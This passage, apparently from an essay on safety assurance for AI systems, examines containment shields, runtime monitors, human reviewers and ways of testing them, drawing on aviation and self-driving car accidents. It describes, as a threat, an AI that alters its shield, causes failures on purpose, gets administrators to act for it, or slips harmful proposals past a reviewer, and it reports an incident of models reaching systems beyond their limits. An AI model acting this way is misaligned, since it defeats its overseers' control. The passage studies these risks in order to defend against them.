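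An imperfect shield might have a flaw that the AI system never finds, which would make the true risk lower. But developers can't assume that a more capable model would miss it too. The bound also holds only if the AI system can't alter the shield, because the assessment doesn't apply to an altered shield.

OpenAI disclosed in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that models under test had reached systems outside their intended limits. This is good evidence that an assumption about enforcement can fail in practice, but one incident doesn't give a failure rate for other designs.

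### Checking assumptions while the system runs

A monitor can reduce the harm that follows when assumption A is false, which the proof doesn't cover because it limits only P(harm | A), the probability of harm given A. Hatfield-Dodds's objection that monitoring would be pointless applies only to an unconditional guarantee.

Suppose again that an assumption fails with probability 0.001, and that the monitor misses the failure or detects it too late in a tenth of cases. In the rest, a fallback takes over, which fails one time in a hundred. The bound then drops from 0.001001 to about 0.00011, a far greater improvement than any stronger proof could achieve. However, the one-tenth figure has to hold for every kind of failure, including any that the AI system causes on purpose.

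*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking whether the observations are recent, whether the model applies to the situation, whether the evidence supports the risk bound and whether the backup could still work. If a check fails, the system should gather more information, change its plan, wait or give up the action. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each learned component have a written statement of the conditions under which its output is reliable. When those conditions fail, the component should report "unknown" or a degraded status, so that the planner doesn't treat an unreliable output as fact. Both papers are research proposals, so they don't establish how many failures such checks would catch.

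A check helps only if it leaves enough time to recover. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona hit and killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never correctly predicted her path. It kept changing its classification of her, and had already done so twice by 4.2 seconds before impact.

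A car travelling at, say, 20 m/s is 84 metres away at that point and can stop in 29 metres by braking at 7 m/s². A monitor that treated an unstable classification as a broken assumption could have started braking in time. At 1.2 seconds before the impact, the car would have been 24 metres away, too close to stop.

Assumptions about how often something happens take much longer to check. Based on 5,000 days of records, the dam's shield used an upper limit of 0.019 on the daily probability of a storm, and it let the controller hold the water at level 4 with the gate half open. If the climate changes and the true probability rises to 0.05, the first storm will arrive after 20 days on average and flood the valley. A monitor that reports the change only once the weather records are 20 times as likely under the higher probability as under the old one needs about 170 days, which is too late to prevent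 this flood, though it can help protect other towns.

Other failures may leave no sign that a monitor is built to detect. Ma and colleagues point out that adjusting a model's probabilities can't add a hazard that the model never represented. Engineers can add an alarm for observations that fit none of the models, but a hazard may produce ordinary observations until the harm occurs.

A monitor that works perfectly can also check the wrong property. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, while other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge was sending the pumps correct commands, but a fault kept them from arriving. A separate unit could warn of low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer discarded its warnings unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed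 between the tanks, which could have raised the alarm much earlier in the flight.

False alarms can also cause harm. On American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997, a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor, working exactly as its designers had specified, rejected the true data and triggered an automatic reset that blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover. This was the reverse of the failure on Qantas flight 72, where computers acted on false data.

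### Harm that passes through people

A system can keep to its permitted outputs and still cause harm through what people do with them. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that many large failures happen because analysts draw the system's boundary too narrowly, covering the machine and its operators but overlooking the wider organisation and society. They expect AI to make this worse, because systems that use natural language become involved in far more of what people do.

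Limiting how much information an answer carries doesn't limit how many people act on it. Suppose 1,000 hospitals need to know whether a certain dose of a new drug is safe. If each asks its own pharmacist, and each pharmacist independently has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, about ten hospitals will get it wrong, and the chance that more than a hundred do is negligible. If they all ask one AI system that can answer only "safe" or "unsafe" and has the same error rate, the expected number of mistaken hospitals is still ten, but there is a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 are wrong. A bound on mass poisoning therefore depends far more on the number of hospitals than on the number of possible answers.

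People can also enlarge the action set. An agent without access to a company's main server may ask an administrator to run a command there. If she agrees, the effect is the same as if the agent had access. A bound that allows for everything people might agree to do for the agent is again close to 1.

Littlewood and Rushby's product bound doesn't apply when the second channel is a human reviewer, because the bound requires a channel that could be perfect, and no reviewer could be. Suppose an agent makes a harmful proposal with probability 0.001, and its reviewer misses 1 per cent of the errors in a training exercise. Multiplying these gives a probability of 0.00001 that a harmful proposal gets through. But the agent's harmful proposals may be mostly ones that look sound to an expert. If the reviewer misses half of the harmful proposals, the probability is 0.0005, fifty times higher.

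A more reliable approach is to limit what people can do with the AI system's answers. An infusion pump with a fixed maximum dose prevents larger doses through that pump, no matter who believed the wrong answer. A health service could let only ten hospitals follow a new recommendation until it has seen the results. Limits like these can make the bound informative again, but they restrict the staff as well as the AI system, so a doctor with a good reason to exceed the maximum dose has to find another way to give it.

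### Testing the enforcement

Ordinary testing can't establish very low failure rates. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if a system has run for n hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is about even. Supporting a rate of one failure per billion hours by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. But if prior analysis has already made assessors 95 per cent confident that the system has no faults, n hours without a failure make it likely that the system will run for another 10n hours without one.

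Both figures assume that the future resembles the past. A shield that has held for a year with one AI model may face a different kind of search for holes when the developers install the next. The developers would need to repeat the tests with each new model, and give the testers full knowledge of the design and a reward for breaking it. Finding a single hole proves that the shield is imperfect, while a failed attack is much weaker evidence that it is sound.

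Getting direct evidence about p_B would require testing many shields rather than testing one shield many times. Littlewood and Rushby interpret p_B as the share of imperfect programs among those a given development process might produce. Researchers could build a varied set of shields with the same verification process and have strong teams attack each one, using the best available AI systems. If none of 299 shields had a hole, p_B would be at most 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that p_B is at most 0.0001 would take about 30,000 shields. The attackers would also have to be good enough to find any hole that exists, which is the hardest part to establish when the system to be contained may be more capable than they are.

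Monitors are easier to test. Engineers can deliberately violate each assumption, for example by weakening a vehicle's brakes on a test track, and compare the time the monitor takes to detect the violation with the time the fallback needs. They should choose the violations without telling the monitor's designers, who could otherwise prepare for those cases.

Researchers could test the effects a system has through people by placing wrong but harmless recommendations among its real ones and recording how many staff follow them, how far they spread and how long it takes before anyone objects. If nearly everyone follows a recommendation within an hour and nobody notices the error for a week, a certificate that covers only the system's outputs gives little information about the harm the system can do.
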